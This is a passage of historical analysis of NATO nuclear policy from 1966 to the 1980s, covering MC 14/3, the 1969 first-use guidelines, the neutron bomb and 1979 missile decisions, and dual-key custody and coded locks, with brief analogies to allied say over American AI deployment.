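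In March 1966 France announced that it was leaving NATO's integrated command. The other fourteen members could now settle defence questions without it, and the Military Committee returned to the question of strategy in October. Ministers approved political guidance for a new strategy on 9 May 1967, fourteen months after the French announcement, and adopted the strategy itself, MC 14/3, in December. Because NATO decided by consensus, France had been able to block changes to the alliance's written strategy for about five years, but it lost that power by leaving the integrated command.

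### The compromise in MC 14/3

The text that NATO (1968) issued offers three responses to an attack:

1. Direct defence. NATO fights at the level the enemy has chosen and tries to stop the attack there. This could include nuclear weapons if political leaders had authorised them.
2. Deliberate escalation. NATO raises the intensity of the fighting in controlled steps, so that the enemy decides that continuing would cost too much.
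3. General nuclear response. NATO launches massive strikes against the enemy's nuclear forces, other military targets and, as required, its cities and industry.

NATO would answer a major nuclear attack with the general response. It would meet anything smaller with direct defence first and escalate if that failed. Suggested steps for escalation include opening another front, using nuclear weapons to block an advance, setting off a nuclear explosion as a demonstration, and selective nuclear strikes on military targets.

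The document does not fix when NATO would start using nuclear weapons. That would depend on what the enemy did, how much warning the allies had and used, and how well their conventional forces could hold. The drafters presented some of this uncertainty as an advantage, because they wanted flexibility that would "prevent the potential aggressor from predicting with confidence" what NATO would do.

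Vagueness also allowed governments that disagreed to sign the same text. If Soviet tank armies had crossed the north German plain, an American planner could have cited the passage reserving nuclear war for cases where political, economic and conventional measures had failed, and argued for delaying nuclear use as long as possible. A West German planner could have cited the passage requiring NATO to be visibly prepared to escalate at all times, and asked for a nuclear strike within days. Both would have read the document correctly. Rogers admitted to Nixon that MC 14/3 "tends to paper over" the difference between the American view and that of most allies.

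### What the allies gained

The American position of the early 1960s and the final text compare as follows.

| Issue | What Washington wanted | What NATO adopted |
|---|---|---|
| A large conventional attack | An end to automatic, massive nuclear use | Direct defence first, then controlled escalation |
| Starting to use nuclear weapons | A high threshold, which it never defined | No fixed threshold |
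| Deterring attacks short of full nuclear war | More weight on conventional forces | The threat of escalation as the main deterrent |
| Conventional forces | Stronger ones, close to the border | "Sufficient" forces, as far forward as necessary and possible |

Washington got its main demand, the end of massive retaliation. The allies avoided promising to fight conventionally for any particular length of time, and they kept an explicit link between a war in Europe and the main American arsenal. Pedlow thinks the new element in 1967 was escalation, since the old strategy had already allowed some flexibility. If so, the most distinctive part of MC 14/3 was also the part Europeans cared about most. The Americans conceded little by accepting it, since they had not asked NATO to give up first use of nuclear weapons.

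European governments probably had more influence on when NATO would actually have used nuclear weapons by limiting the size of their armies than through the rules. *Nukleares Skalpell oder Damoklesschwert*, the historian Schmid's study of declassified papers, reports that in 1969 some British officers thought NATO could sustain a conventional defence for only a few days. That June, General Sir Desmond Fitzpatrick, who commanded the British army in Germany, expected to need about 60 nuclear weapons in the first 30 hours on the British part of the front alone. British plans allowed 31 days to bring in 90,000 reinforcements and 68,000 tonnes of supplies.

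American pressure could not change this quickly. Washington had asked the allies for years to equip more of their aircraft for conventional as well as nuclear missions. In December 1969 ministers approved NATO's *MC 48/3*, the companion document on carrying out the strategy, which called for the same thing. But Rogers had reported that January that the allies were still reluctant to pay for the training and munitions. A few weeks after his report, President Nixon told his National Security Council that "flexible response is baloney", and pointed to the other side's greater numbers.

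The allies influenced NATO's nuclear choices by keeping their conventional forces weak, which made an early decision to use nuclear weapons more likely. Many of them wanted this, but the weapons would have exploded in Germany.

### Who drafted the guidelines

MC 14/3 listed nuclear options without explaining how to choose among them. At the NPG's April 1968 meeting in The Hague, Clark Clifford, McNamara's successor, told the other ministers that his main impression of the subject was "one of uncertainty". He doubted that tactical nuclear weapons could make up for a shortage of NATO troops if both sides used them, or that a nuclear war could stay local.

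At the same meeting General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed adding a clear set of cases for nuclear use to the strategy, a sort of handbook that he thought would speed up decisions in a crisis. Denis Healey, the British defence secretary, warned that the list of studies Washington proposed could keep the group busy for "a generation", and thought it a mistake to think in terms of a nuclear "Rule Book" for every weapon and every front. He wanted guidance soon on some intermediate step between losing a conventional war and starting a strategic nuclear one.

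Rogers describes the same disagreement over pace, with the European members of the NPG pressing for early guidelines and the United States urging careful study before NATO adopted any. The Europeans largely got their way. On 11 October 1968 the NPG, meeting in Bonn, invited Britain and West Germany to draft tentative political guidelines for NATO's military authorities on the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. The two governments began in November and aimed to circulate drafts by March, so that ministers could discuss them in London at the end of May.

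Writers on NATO often call the result the Healey-Schröder paper, after Healey and the West German defence minister, Gerhard Schröder. Both men were in office while their governments wrote it, but it is less clear how much of the text either minister wrote. On 7 May 1969 Healey told Parliament that the NPG would consider the "Anglo-German study" that month (Hansard, 1969). Helmut Schmidt had replaced Schröder by the time NATO adopted the guidelines.

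The joint drafting worried some people in Britain. Frank Allaun, a Labour MP, suggested that West Germany might support it because it gave the West Germans more control over nuclear weapons. Healey replied that "everything is possible", but that the NPG had done more than anything before it to deal with the problem of nuclear control.

In January 1969 the drafters still disagreed on two points. The first was whether to address predelegation, which means letting military commanders decide on nuclear use without first asking political leaders. The second was whether to limit the weapons' explosive power, and so the fallout, according to where NATO would use them. Rogers does not report which government took which side, but West Germany had the more obvious interest in limits, since many of the weapons would have exploded there.

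Washington had asked both governments to keep in touch as they worked. It wanted the drafts to be realistic about the risks of nuclear use and to avoid an open split over strategy. Rogers was fairly relaxed about the outcome. He expected Britain, a nuclear power off the Continent, and West Germany, a non-nuclear state on it, to moderate each other's positions. Any American objections would then be mostly about "degree and emphasis".

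The White House still prepared carefully for the London meeting. In *National Security Study Memorandum 44*, Kissinger (1969) ordered a study of the critical differences between the United States and its allies and of the American options. The NPG adopted the Provisional Political Guidelines for the Initial Defensive Tactical Use of Nuclear Weapons by NATO in November 1969, and NATO's defence ministers approved them in Brussels in December. Schmid describes them as criteria for deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first, and finds that the drafters left some parts vague on purpose. The guidelines were therefore much closer in form to what Healey had wanted than to Wheeler's handbook.

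### First use as a signal

*No Annihilation Without Representation* explains that the guidelines treated NATO's first use of nuclear weapons mainly as a signal of resolve. NATO might hit a few military targets, for example, and then leave Soviet leaders to consider what would follow if their army kept advancing. The strike would succeed if they stopped, even if it barely changed the balance of forces on the battlefield.

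*Basics of a New Nuclear Strategy for NATO* (Kamp, 2025) sees a fairly clear division behind this. Most of the American military wanted nuclear weapons to change the course of the battle, while most Europeans wanted them to change the attacker's view of the risks. The text was closer to the European position on this point.

Europeans did not invent the idea of using a nuclear weapon as a signal, however. In October 1961 the American ambassador to NATO, Thomas Finletter, defended a planning paper that included a nuclear demonstration. According to NATO (1961), his personal view was that it would be a last step, after all other persuasion had failed, "to try to save the world from hydrogen war". One idea from the period was to explode a low-yield bomb over the Baltic Sea. The Berlin plans and MC 14/3 both included a similar demonstration.

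Some American civilians also doubted that nuclear weapons could win a battle, as Clifford's questions in The Hague show. So the British and West German drafters had sympathisers in Washington, and their main opponents were American generals. This makes the guidelines weaker evidence that allies changed the American government's mind, because the allies may have helped one side of an argument inside it.

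The American influence on demonstrations is easier to trace. A paper the United States gave the NPG in October 1968 warned that the Soviet Union might retaliate even against a very limited strike, and that the more clearly NATO marked an explosion as a demonstration, the less it would deter. Soviet leaders could have taken a bomb over empty sea as proof that NATO was afraid to do any damage.

The other members accepted these points, though Rogers noticed that they still tended to think using a few weapons was safer than using many. They agreed to keep the option but to aim at real targets instead of remote areas, a change that closely follows the American argument. By March 1970, Allaun was asking Healey about a NATO proposal for initial use "against a real target" (Hansard, 1970).

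### Targets and territory

The hardest question for Europeans was whose territory NATO would strike. According to Kamp, American officials preferred targets in Europe, including some in NATO countries, and wanted to avoid Soviet territory for as long as possible because they feared direct retaliation. Europeans wanted strikes on the Soviet Union because they did not want the two superpowers to fight a nuclear war in Europe and come out of it largely unharmed.

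The Americans initially got their way. Under the new strategy, NATO's selective strikes would fall on NATO territory, on the Soviet Union's Warsaw Pact allies or at sea, and NATO would attack the Soviet Union only in a general nuclear response. Targets for a first strike could include a railway junction in East Germany or Poland, or a West German valley full of Soviet tanks. Kamp writes that Washington later made gradual concessions and agreed to discuss possible targets regularly with all the allies in the NPG.

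Atomic demolition munitions raised the question of territory even more directly, because NATO would have set them off on its own soil to block an invasion. Some allied governments and many officers thought them less likely to provoke escalation than other nuclear weapons, because they were plainly defensive. But they had to be set off early, near the border, before the enemy had passed, so some allies wanted predelegation, which the United States refused.

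The disagreement faded partly because West Germany changed its mind. Rogers reported that its officials had "noticeably cooled" on the munitions after examining the destruction that using them would cause in Germany. By January 1969 the closest thing to a consensus was that NATO could not count on early release of these weapons and should plan accordingly. The American position prevailed, though the Germans seem to have been persuaded more by the studies than by pressure.

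Voters learned little of this. In May 1970 a British MP asked Healey whether a "tactical target" could include a city. Healey answered that the matter was extremely important and that the NPG had considered it and made considerable progress (Hansard 1970).

### The second strike

The guidelines covered only the first use of nuclear weapons. If NATO had fired five at a Soviet tank army and the army had kept coming, or the Soviets had fired five back, NATO could have stopped, fired more, or asked for a strategic attack on the Soviet Union. Stopping would probably have meant losing the war. More tactical strikes would have turned Germany into a nuclear battlefield, and a strategic attack would have brought Soviet missiles down on American cities. Each of these choices would have been intolerable to at least one ally.

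By early 1969, before planners started drafting the guidelines, the NPG had concluded from its own studies that using nuclear weapons first was not necessarily in NATO's interest. Nobody proposed renouncing first use, because the allies thought that would weaken deterrence. The United States pressed the group to consider escalation after first use, and Rogers told Nixon that many allies were reluctant because they saw no solution. None of the studies had shown how NATO could use more than a small fraction of its tactical weapons without destroying most of Europe.

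The guidelines therefore stayed provisional. NATO did not agree on follow-on use, meaning further strikes if the first failed to end the war, until it adopted the General Political Guidelines in 1986. Kamp judges that the 1986 guidelines mainly reflected the European preference for using nuclear weapons as a political signal, rather than the American military's preference for using them in large numbers. They also came with agreed procedures for consultation.

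For supporters of the first view, this is some of the better evidence that the NPG gave allies influence over American policy. The disagreement was long-standing, the American military cared about it, and the outcome was closer to the European side. But the allies waited seventeen years for that outcome, and the Berlin Wall fell three years later. In 1999 NATO announced that it no longer kept standing peacetime plans for nuclear use, so the guidelines had governed actual planning for at most a little over a decade.

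### How far the allies shaped the rules

West Germany and Britain clearly reached the third level of voice in 1969. They wrote the first draft of a NATO policy on both American and British weapons, sooner than Washington had wanted and in a looser form than its top general had proposed. The smaller allies had much less influence. Belgium, Denmark and Greece, which held the rotating seats in the NPG in early 1969, could comment on a draft, and allies without seats had to wait for the defence ministers' meeting. West Germany's role is stronger evidence of allied influence than Britain's, because Britain had nuclear weapons of its own.

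The drafters' influence was also limited. They were writing for NATO's military authorities, so the guidelines could affect which strikes SACEUR would request and how he would justify them, but did not bind the president, who would decide on those requests. Allies who help write rules for American AI would face the same distinction between rules for the people who operate a model and rules for the government that can overrule those people.

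The guidelines may not even have changed military thinking. General Fitzpatrick's estimate of 60 weapons in 30 hours, which dates from the same months as the Anglo-German draft, describes a nuclear battle rather than a carefully chosen signal. In August 1970, nine months after the NPG adopted the guidelines, Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote of the tactical weapons in Europe that "we have no rational doctrine for their use". He may have been exaggerating to win support for a new review, but he plainly did not think the allies had supplied a rational doctrine.

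The largest gap in the evidence is what Washington changed between the Anglo-German draft and the final text. Rogers wrote before any draft existed, so his memorandum gives American expectations but no amendments. NATO's published collection of its strategy documents from 1949 to 1969 includes MC 14/3 and MC 48/3 but not the guidelines. Several records would help to settle the matter:

- The Anglo-German drafts of spring 1969, set beside the text of November. If the signal, the targets and the limits on yield survived in the drafters' wording, the allies' influence was considerable.
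- The American study that Kissinger ordered, which the State Department sent him on 8 May, and the minutes of the meeting that discussed it a week later. Both are in the Nixon papers at the US National Archives. They should show which allied proposals Washington disliked and which it thought worth resisting.
- The minutes of the NPG's meetings in May and November 1969, which would show whether smaller allies changed anything.
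- SACEUR's nuclear plans from before and after 1969. If they still called for dozens of weapons in the first days of a war, the allies had won a change in wording that NATO's commanders did not carry into their plans.

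## Did allies have a say over which weapons were deployed?

The 1969 guidelines covered the use of weapons that were mostly already in Europe. Allies also had to decide whether to accept new weapons, and they had more bargaining power in those negotiations.

### Stationing a weapon and using it

Deciding to station a nuclear weapon took years, whereas a decision to use one might have taken hours and could not have been reversed. The United States had to develop and pay for the weapon, a host government had to provide a site, and parliaments on both sides of the Atlantic could object. Desmaele notes that adding or removing American weapons in Europe requires an agreement between Washington and the host country, so a host could refuse.

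Governments could also reopen the question later. In 1989 NATO's defence ministers gave in to a West German demand to postpone a decision on modernising Lance, a short-range nuclear missile. They did so reluctantly, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Rebuffing Bonn's Unilateral Attempt to Torpedo NATO Policy*, a paper very critical of West Germany.

These features may make stationing a closer precedent than nuclear use for decisions about deploying AI. A company usually prepares for months before it releases a model, and it can withdraw one that it runs on its own computers. The comparison is imperfect because a missile does nothing until someone fires it, while a model starts working as soon as a company deploys it. Many AI deployments also need no allied territory.

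### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb, officially the enhanced radiation warhead, was a small hydrogen bomb with less blast and more radiation than an ordinary nuclear warhead. The US Army wanted it for Lance missiles and artillery shells, to stop Soviet tanks while doing less damage to the surrounding German towns. According to *The Neutron Bomb in America, 1975-1981* (Viola 2015), American officials had presented the Lance plan to NATO in 1976, but President Carter first learned of the warhead from the *Washington Post* in June 1977. Carter had been in office for less than five months, and had promised in his inaugural address to work towards eliminating nuclear weapons.

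Carter wanted European governments to share the responsibility. In a telephone call that September, Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, advised him not to press the Europeans yet. Carter answered that he did not want to go ahead and "get shot down later as some sort of international ogre", according to the State Department. *Carter says neutron delay test of Kremlin* (The Press, 1978) reported that he also promised to decide only after full consultation with NATO.

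The American position was that a decision to produce the weapon could not be separated from a decision to deploy it, because it could only be used in Europe. In January 1978 Schmidt told the American ambassador, Walter Stoessel, that this in effect asked Europeans to decide on production. He thought that was especially hard for West Germany, which had agreed not to be a nuclear power. The conversation appears in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Federal Republic of Germany*. Schmidt proposed a different order:

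1. The president would decide by himself to produce the weapon.
2. The United States would use it as a bargaining chip in arms talks with the Soviet Union.
3. If the talks failed and deployment became necessary, Carter could "rely on him".

By March the two governments had agreed on a three-step plan whose last step was to deploy neutron weapons in West Germany. Schmidt's conditions made Washington publicly responsible for producing the weapon and let him tell voters that NATO had tried to negotiate first, but they did not give him control over it.

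In mid-March the Dutch parliament forbade deployment in the Netherlands. At about the same time, Carter changed his mind and no longer wanted to go ahead with production. The reporter Richard Burt gave this timing in an interview in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Carter and the Neutron Bomb*.

On 31 March Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, went to Hamburg to tell Chancellor Schmidt, who had about twelve hours' warning. Christopher reported in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram from the Embassy in the United Kingdom* that Schmidt "could not hide his astonishment". Schmidt wanted Carter to know that Bonn had agreed to everything and had worked hard to persuade others. When he asked which allies had reservations, Christopher named the Netherlands, Norway, Denmark and Belgium, and confirmed that West Germany was not among them.

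Schmidt did not contest the decision, which he said was the president's alone. He asked Carter to present it that way, and to wait until the West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, had visited Washington. A few days later he sent Carter an urgent cable. On 7 April, three days after Genscher's visit, Carter deferred production instead of cancelling it (Carter, 1978, *Enhanced Radiation Weapons Statement by the President*). He also ordered work on new Lance and artillery warheads that could take the neutron components later. Schmidt may have helped turn a cancellation into a postponement, but many of Carter's advisers also wanted to keep the option open.

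Schmidt now had to defend a decision he had not made. He told parliament that West Germany had informed Washington six months earlier that it was ready to accept the weapons, according to The Press' *Support for Carter* (1978). His government had taken an unpopular position and got nothing for it. State Department records show that he told Carter after the debate that the opposition had criticised them both harshly, but that he had won by fifteen votes, more than his normal majority.

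Viola disputes that reluctant allies stopped the neutron bomb. He argues that Carter thought the weapon had little military use and feared that using it would lead to a larger nuclear war. Carter still quietly ordered some of its components in October 1978, and in 1980 he told a visiting West German politician that "we are still building the neutron bomb". But in August 1978 Carter had written that he would produce and deploy it if Europeans committed themselves to accept it. Neither Schmidt's consent nor the Dutch refusal settled the matter. Most likely, European hesitation made it politically harder for Carter to go ahead with a weapon he did not much value.

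Ronald Reagan approved production of the neutron bomb in 1981 but kept the weapons in storage, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Neutron Bomb*. Production could therefore be separated from deployment, as Schmidt had argued.

### From Schmidt's speech to 572 missiles

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began to build the SS-20, a mobile missile that could reach most of Western Europe but not the United States. Meanwhile the superpowers were negotiating SALT II, a treaty to hold their long-range arsenals at roughly equal levels. Schmidt thought this combination was dangerous, because if American and Soviet long-range forces cancelled each other out, the Soviet advantage in other forces would matter more. In a London speech in October 1977, he warned that SALT "magnifies the significance of the disparities" between East and West, as quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Missiles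 in Europe*. Time's *Meting Moscow's Threat* reports that British officials later claimed to have noticed the problem first and to have sent Washington a note about it early in 1977.

The same month, the NPG turned an existing task force into the High Level Group, under an American chairman. *Thirtieth Anniversary of NATO's Dual-Track Decision* (Burr 2009) traces the group's work through declassified cables. By spring 1978 the group favoured an "evolutionary upward adjustment" in longer-range nuclear weapons based in Europe, but had not defined what that meant. The Carter administration had not endorsed the idea and was not convinced that it needed to answer the SS-20 at all.

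The disagreement was still unresolved in October. An American official told West German diplomats that the strategic situation had "not fundamentally changed", although perceptions of it had. Walter Stützle of the West German defence ministry replied that "reality was changed". The British privately thought the West Germans had overreacted, but supported new missiles to avoid a loss of confidence within NATO.

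American officials changed their position largely because they were worried about West Germany. In August 1978 the State Department's experts described it as the most important military power in Europe. They noted that domestic and international consensus denied it nuclear weapons, and thought it would probably need concrete reassurance from time to time. An interagency study that month called the status quo a "completely inadequate" response to German concerns. The neutron bomb affair had also made it harder for Carter to dismiss the issue.

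West Germany would accept new missiles only if NATO also offered arms talks and other allies took missiles too. It feared "political and strategic isolation" if it were the only host. According to Time's *Disarming Threat to Stability*, Schmidt insisted that at least one other host be on the Continent, so Britain alone would not be enough.

In April 1979 the NPG's ministers, meeting at an air force base in Florida, endorsed the group's report as a basis for further work. It had settled on several criteria for the new force:

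- enough range to reach Soviet territory
- a total within an agreed range, which censors have removed from the declassified text
- an emphasis on land-based weapons, which Europeans and Russians could see
- the widest possible participation by allies
- a mixture of ballistic and cruise missiles

The United States then proposed the number and mix of missiles. The US Government's *US Proposal for NATO Long-Range TNF Modernization* (1979) explained that Washington had agreed on a single programme and, as the group's chairman, was forwarding it for a meeting on 10 and 11 September. The proposed figure was at the upper end of the agreed range. Ten days after the meeting, a draft of the group's final report recommended 572 missiles. The allies had therefore helped to set the limits but mostly endorsed the number Washington proposed.

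The plan eventually divided the missiles as follows:

- West Germany: 108 Pershing II ballistic missiles and 96 cruise missiles
- Britain: 160 cruise missiles
- Italy: 112 cruise missiles
- Belgium and the Netherlands: 48 cruise missiles each

NATO deliberately did not try to match the Soviet total, because an equal force might have revived the allies' old fear of a nuclear war confined to Europe. Each missile had one warhead. The United States would pay for the missiles unless a host country chose to buy them to get a second key, an option Britain later argued over.

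### The allies who objected

On 6 October 1979 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to reduce his medium-range missiles in the western Soviet Union if NATO deployed no new ones. Schmidt and the Italian prime minister, Francesco Cossiga, agreed that the offer would not stop them, according to a British telegram published by the Margaret Thatcher Foundation.

On 28 November Denmark's representative proposed postponing the decision for six months while NATO demanded an immediate Soviet freeze, but nobody supported him. The Dutch ambassador suggested approving some production at once and deciding on deployment after arms talks. David Aaron, the White House representative, called that split "artificial and simply not feasible", since Congress would not pay for missiles that had no agreed deployment site. Schmidt had suggested a similar split for the neutron bomb, and Stoessel had given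 him a similar answer.

The Dutch won a concession on wording at a meeting in early November, when the other allies agreed to mention the possibility of arms control so successful that NATO could suspend its own plans. NATO's ministers adopted the dual-track decision on 12 December. In the communiqué, which German History in Documents and Images reprints, they also promised to withdraw 1,000 American warheads from Europe. This let governments say that NATO's arsenal was not growing, and it was a small concession for the Pentagon, which had wanted to remove these outdated weapons for years.

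Belgium and the Netherlands signed with reservations. Belgium would accept its missiles in six months if arms talks had made no progress, and the Dutch would wait two years before deciding. A small ally could delay missiles on its own territory but could not stop the programme.

### What it cost at home

The missiles were due in late 1983, which gave opponents four years to organise. Geiger's *Controversies Over the Double Zero Option* describes the pressure on Schmidt from within his own Social Democratic Party, where many saw better relations with the East as central to the party's identity and feared a new arms race. By 1983 more than four million West Germans had signed the Krefeld Appeal, a petition demanding that the government withdraw its consent.

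Schmidt and Genscher threatened to resign if their parties abandoned the decision. They also spent 1981 lobbying for a "zero option", under which NATO would deploy nothing if the Soviet Union scrapped its SS-20s and similar missiles. Reagan adopted it as the American position that November, partly because of West German lobbying and partly because Richard Perle and other Pentagon hawks backed it, expecting Moscow to refuse. Moscow did refuse, but the same formula became central to the 1987 treaty that eliminated the missiles.

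Schmidt's coalition collapsed in autumn 1982, partly because so many Social Democrats had turned against the missiles. His successor, Helmut Kohl, gave up the condition Schmidt had fought for. On his first visit to Washington as chancellor, Kohl promised to deploy even if every other European government backed out, which surprised experienced members of his staff.

In June 1983 Kohl and Vice President George Bush visited Krefeld, where activists had launched the petition. Protesters cut off the electricity during the ceremony and attacked the motorcade. Bush wrote to Reagan that they should keep firmly to the schedule but do all they could to ease Kohl's problems. Kohl's government had lobbied the United States for compromises at the arms talks to help it win over the public, and the United States offered them in March, September and November. On 22 November, after a 23-hour debate, the West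 German parliament reaffirmed the deployment. The first Pershing IIs arrived within hours, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks the next day.

### European initiative or American management?

Supporters of a European reading can point out that Britain and West Germany raised the problem while Washington doubted it was serious, and that the allied group favoured new missiles before Carter did. West Germany's conditions also explain much of the final design. Without them, NATO might have put the missiles in fewer countries and made a weaker offer of talks.

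The American reading rests on officials' internal papers. One, prepared for a White House meeting in April 1979, gave "US leadership" and European confidence as reasons to act, and named West German doubts about American reliability as the greatest danger. The officials thought it too candid to show the allies without changes. On this reading, the missiles were meant to keep West Germany content, and Americans chaired the group and chose the number of missiles. Geiger adds that NATO had been urging nuclear modernisation since the mid-1970s, regardless of the SS-20, so Schmidt's speech was not the only origin of the decision.

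The two readings are more compatible than they seem. American officials managed West Germany by giving it much of what it asked for, despite their own initial judgement of the military need, and they recorded their reasons in internal papers. The 1979 decision is therefore stronger evidence of allied influence than the 1969 guidelines, for which no comparable record of American motives is available. But the influence belonged mainly to West Germany, whose territory and loyalty Washington could not replace, while Denmark, which was not going to host any missiles, persuaded no one.

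The allies' influence also ended at deployment. Betts regards the missiles and the 1987 treaty as symbolic boosts to American credibility that gave the allies no additional control.

The 1979 plan fixed one weakness of the neutron bomb plan. In 1978 Schmidt had committed himself before Carter had, so Carter could back out and leave Schmidt with the political damage. In 1979 ministers announced the decision together, and the American proposal called for deployments to begin almost simultaneously in every host country. An ally that agrees to host an American AI data centre would want the same protection, with Washington publishing its commitments on the same day as the ally.

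## Did shared keys and host territory give allies a veto?

An allied government had already used most of its bargaining power over whether to accept American nuclear weapons by the time they arrived. It could still try to control their use by holding one of two keys, so that nobody could fire a weapon without its agreement, or by refusing the use of its troops, bases and roads. Either method could give it a real veto, but only over weapons on its own soil.

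### How a dual-key weapon worked

Under a dual-key arrangement, the ally usually owned the aircraft, missile or gun, and the United States owned the warhead. Often there were no physical keys. For example, American soldiers guarded the bombs meant for West German aircraft, and West Germany's "key" was its power to keep its pilots on the ground.

The United States required three agreements with an ally before it supplied warheads for that ally's forces, according to *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978), an internal Pentagon study by the Office of the Assistant to the Secretary of Defense (Atomic Energy). A cooperation agreement let the Americans share classified information. A stockpile agreement covered storage, custody and release. A technical arrangement between the two armed services covered practical matters such as maintenance and housing for the American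 guards. The president also had to approve sending the warheads abroad. Congressional inspectors later found that Washington had signed stockpile agreements with some allies that had no cooperation agreement.

In a war, a strike by an ally's forces would have followed the steps below. The description of release and transfer comes from a July 1962 memorandum from General Taylor to President Kennedy, which summarised a staff officer's research and had no official status.

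| Step | What would have happened | Who could have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | American soldiers guard the warhead, apart from the ally's launcher where practical | The United States |
| Release | The president releases the warhead to the American commander in Europe, who is also SACEUR | The United States |
| Transfer | American soldiers hand the warhead to the allied unit | The United States |
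| Delivery | The allied crew flies the mission or fires the weapon | The host government |

The host could have vetoed a strike, but only at the last step and only if its own troops obeyed it. In a war SACEUR would have commanded many allied units, and some people worried that these units might use nuclear weapons on his orders without asking their own governments. According to *No Annihilation Without Representation*, West Germany proposed to Washington in 1967 that Bonn should have to confirm any selective nuclear use by German forces under SACEUR's command.

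Thor and Jupiter missiles did have physical keys. The United States placed Thors in Britain and Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. Crews had to be able to fire them quickly, and fitting a stored warhead would have taken too long, so the warheads stayed on the missiles. The United States instead kept control through the launch keys, since a missile would not fire unless an American officer turned his key as well.

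This strained American law, which barred any foreign government from possessing an American atomic weapon. In December 1957 Secretary of State Dulles promised the allies warheads "under U.S. custody". The Atomic Energy Act does not use the word "custody". NATO's military headquarters took custody to mean that nobody could get at a weapon without permission except by "an act of force", but did not define how much force. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, objected that this was not the exclusive American possession Congress had intended. The Pentagon conceded that two keys meant joint control of the missile system, but argued that the United States still fully possessed the warhead because the American officer could always prevent the launch.

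The committee's staff disagreed. Ramey, in *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, judged that the United States had at most joint custody. He also complained that the committee had learned of the two-key system officially only by asking, and that the Pentagon kept the system formally secret while letting journalists photograph it at a base in England. The legal dispute mattered a great deal to Congress but less for the British veto, since a British officer could have stopped a launch under either interpretation by refusing to turn his key.

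### Loose custody in the late 1950s

The keys gave each country a veto only if its own officers held its key. Betts recounts that in 1959 a congressman visiting a Thor missile site found that the British officer on duty had both keys, and that the Defense Department was "indifferent" when the congressman raised the matter.

In January 1960 SACEUR decided to put NATO's nuclear strike forces on constant alert, with complete American weapons aboard allied aircraft. The procedures took effect in July, and the Joint Committee learned of them only afterwards. In November and December 1960 a group from the committee, led by Representative Chet Holifield, toured NATO bases. At an airfield in West Germany they found German pilots in the cockpits of the armed aircraft. A single American enlisted man guarded each aircraft, or sometimes two, and his instructions for stopping an unauthorised take-off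 were unclear or impractical.

The inspectors worried that a mentally disturbed person, a group of rebellious officers or the host government itself might seize a weapon. Holifield later told General Lemnitzer that the Americans had "just a token custody", according to the transcript of a closed committee hearing in September 1962. He also recalled a base that relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach SACEUR in Paris.

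Careless officers only partly explain this. Betts cites evidence that President Eisenhower wanted the allies eventually to have real control of the weapons, with the United States keeping "titular possession only". In practice West Germany had more than a veto over the bombs on its alert aircraft, but no agreement entitled it to use them, and it could not openly rely on doing so. Betts finds no sign that the arrangement reassured European strategists who doubted American promises, since few people outside the armed forces knew about it.

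### Coded locks

Holifield's group recommended coded locks for every American nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. President Kennedy was also worried, and he and McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, stopped sending weapons for allied forces until there were plans to install the locks, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified records. On 6 June 1962 Kennedy ordered the locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those of American units. *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (The White House, 1962) contains the order and the advice behind it.

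Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, had offered him five options. The narrowest covered only the Jupiter missiles and the bombs on allied alert aircraft. Kennedy chose the widest, at a cost of about $23 million. Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in rising order of difficulty:

- stop a disturbed individual from setting off a weapon
- meet the legal and political requirements for American control
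- prevent American or allied troops from using a weapon without authority during a crisis or battle
- make a weapon useless to a group or a foreign government that seized it

He thought the available locks would probably be decisive against a disturbed individual and would certainly deter unauthorised use by troops. The locks could not fully protect a stolen weapon, because thieves with enough time might get round them. Full protection would require designing weapons that destroyed themselves when someone tampered with them.

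Most bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that opened only with a preset number. On bombs that could not easily take one, a mechanical combination lock would cover the socket for the arming plug, which the crew had to insert before the bomb would work. For short-range missiles and artillery shells, the Americans would keep the plugs in safes that could destroy their contents.

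The locks moved control back to Washington only if senior people kept the codes. Wiesner pointed out that commanders at any level could hold them. In an emergency, Washington could give the codes to the American officer guarding the weapon, which would make it as ready to use as it was before the locks.

Not all American officers welcomed the locks. In the 1962 hearing Lemnitzer, who was about to become SACEUR, warned that American troops might be unable to use their own weapons if a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters or cut communications. Holifield, who had wanted the locks as a safeguard against losing weapons on allied soil, agreed with him about weapons that only Americans handled, such as those on American ships. Kennedy's government kept to the wider programme, which received the highest national priority in March 1963, as the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest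 National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) shows.

The locks ended the unofficial power to fire that some hosts had, but they did not affect the hosts' veto. Allies may have gained a little from the locks on American units' weapons, which made it harder for an American officer in their country to start a nuclear war without authority. The locks could not protect them from a president's decision to start one.

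Critics have since argued that nuclear sharing breaks the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Burroughs (1999), in *Two Legal Issues Confronting NATO and the Non-Proliferation Regime*, calls it a violation on its face because it transfers control of nuclear weapons to non-nuclear countries. The United States answers that it keeps control of the weapons in peacetime and that the treaty would no longer bind it in a general war.

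### What each government negotiated

In the 1950s some governments accepted American nuclear weapons without asking for a veto. The West German and Italian governments did not even ask when or how the United States might use the weapons it stored in their countries, according to the National Security Archive's *The U.S. Nuclear Presence in Western Europe, 1954-1962, Part I*. Britain's arrangements were informal at first. In 1947 the heads of the American and British air forces agreed orally to build storage for American atomic weapons in Britain, and Churchill later gave his approval orally.

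As the weapons multiplied, governments began to ask for more, and they obtained quite different rights.

**Britain** had the strongest promise, a joint decision by the president and the prime minister. By 1961 it covered American bombers flying from British bases, Britain's own bombers when they carried American weapons, and forces in Britain assigned to SACEUR. It did not cover American Polaris submarines, which came under NATO's Atlantic commander, and Washington at first preferred to leave them out. In 1965 President Johnson and Prime Minister Harold Wilson agreed to include forces assigned to any NATO commander, but only those based in Britain or in British territorial waters, including Bermuda's. The agreement also applied to American weapons stored in Britain for Dutch anti-submarine aircraft.

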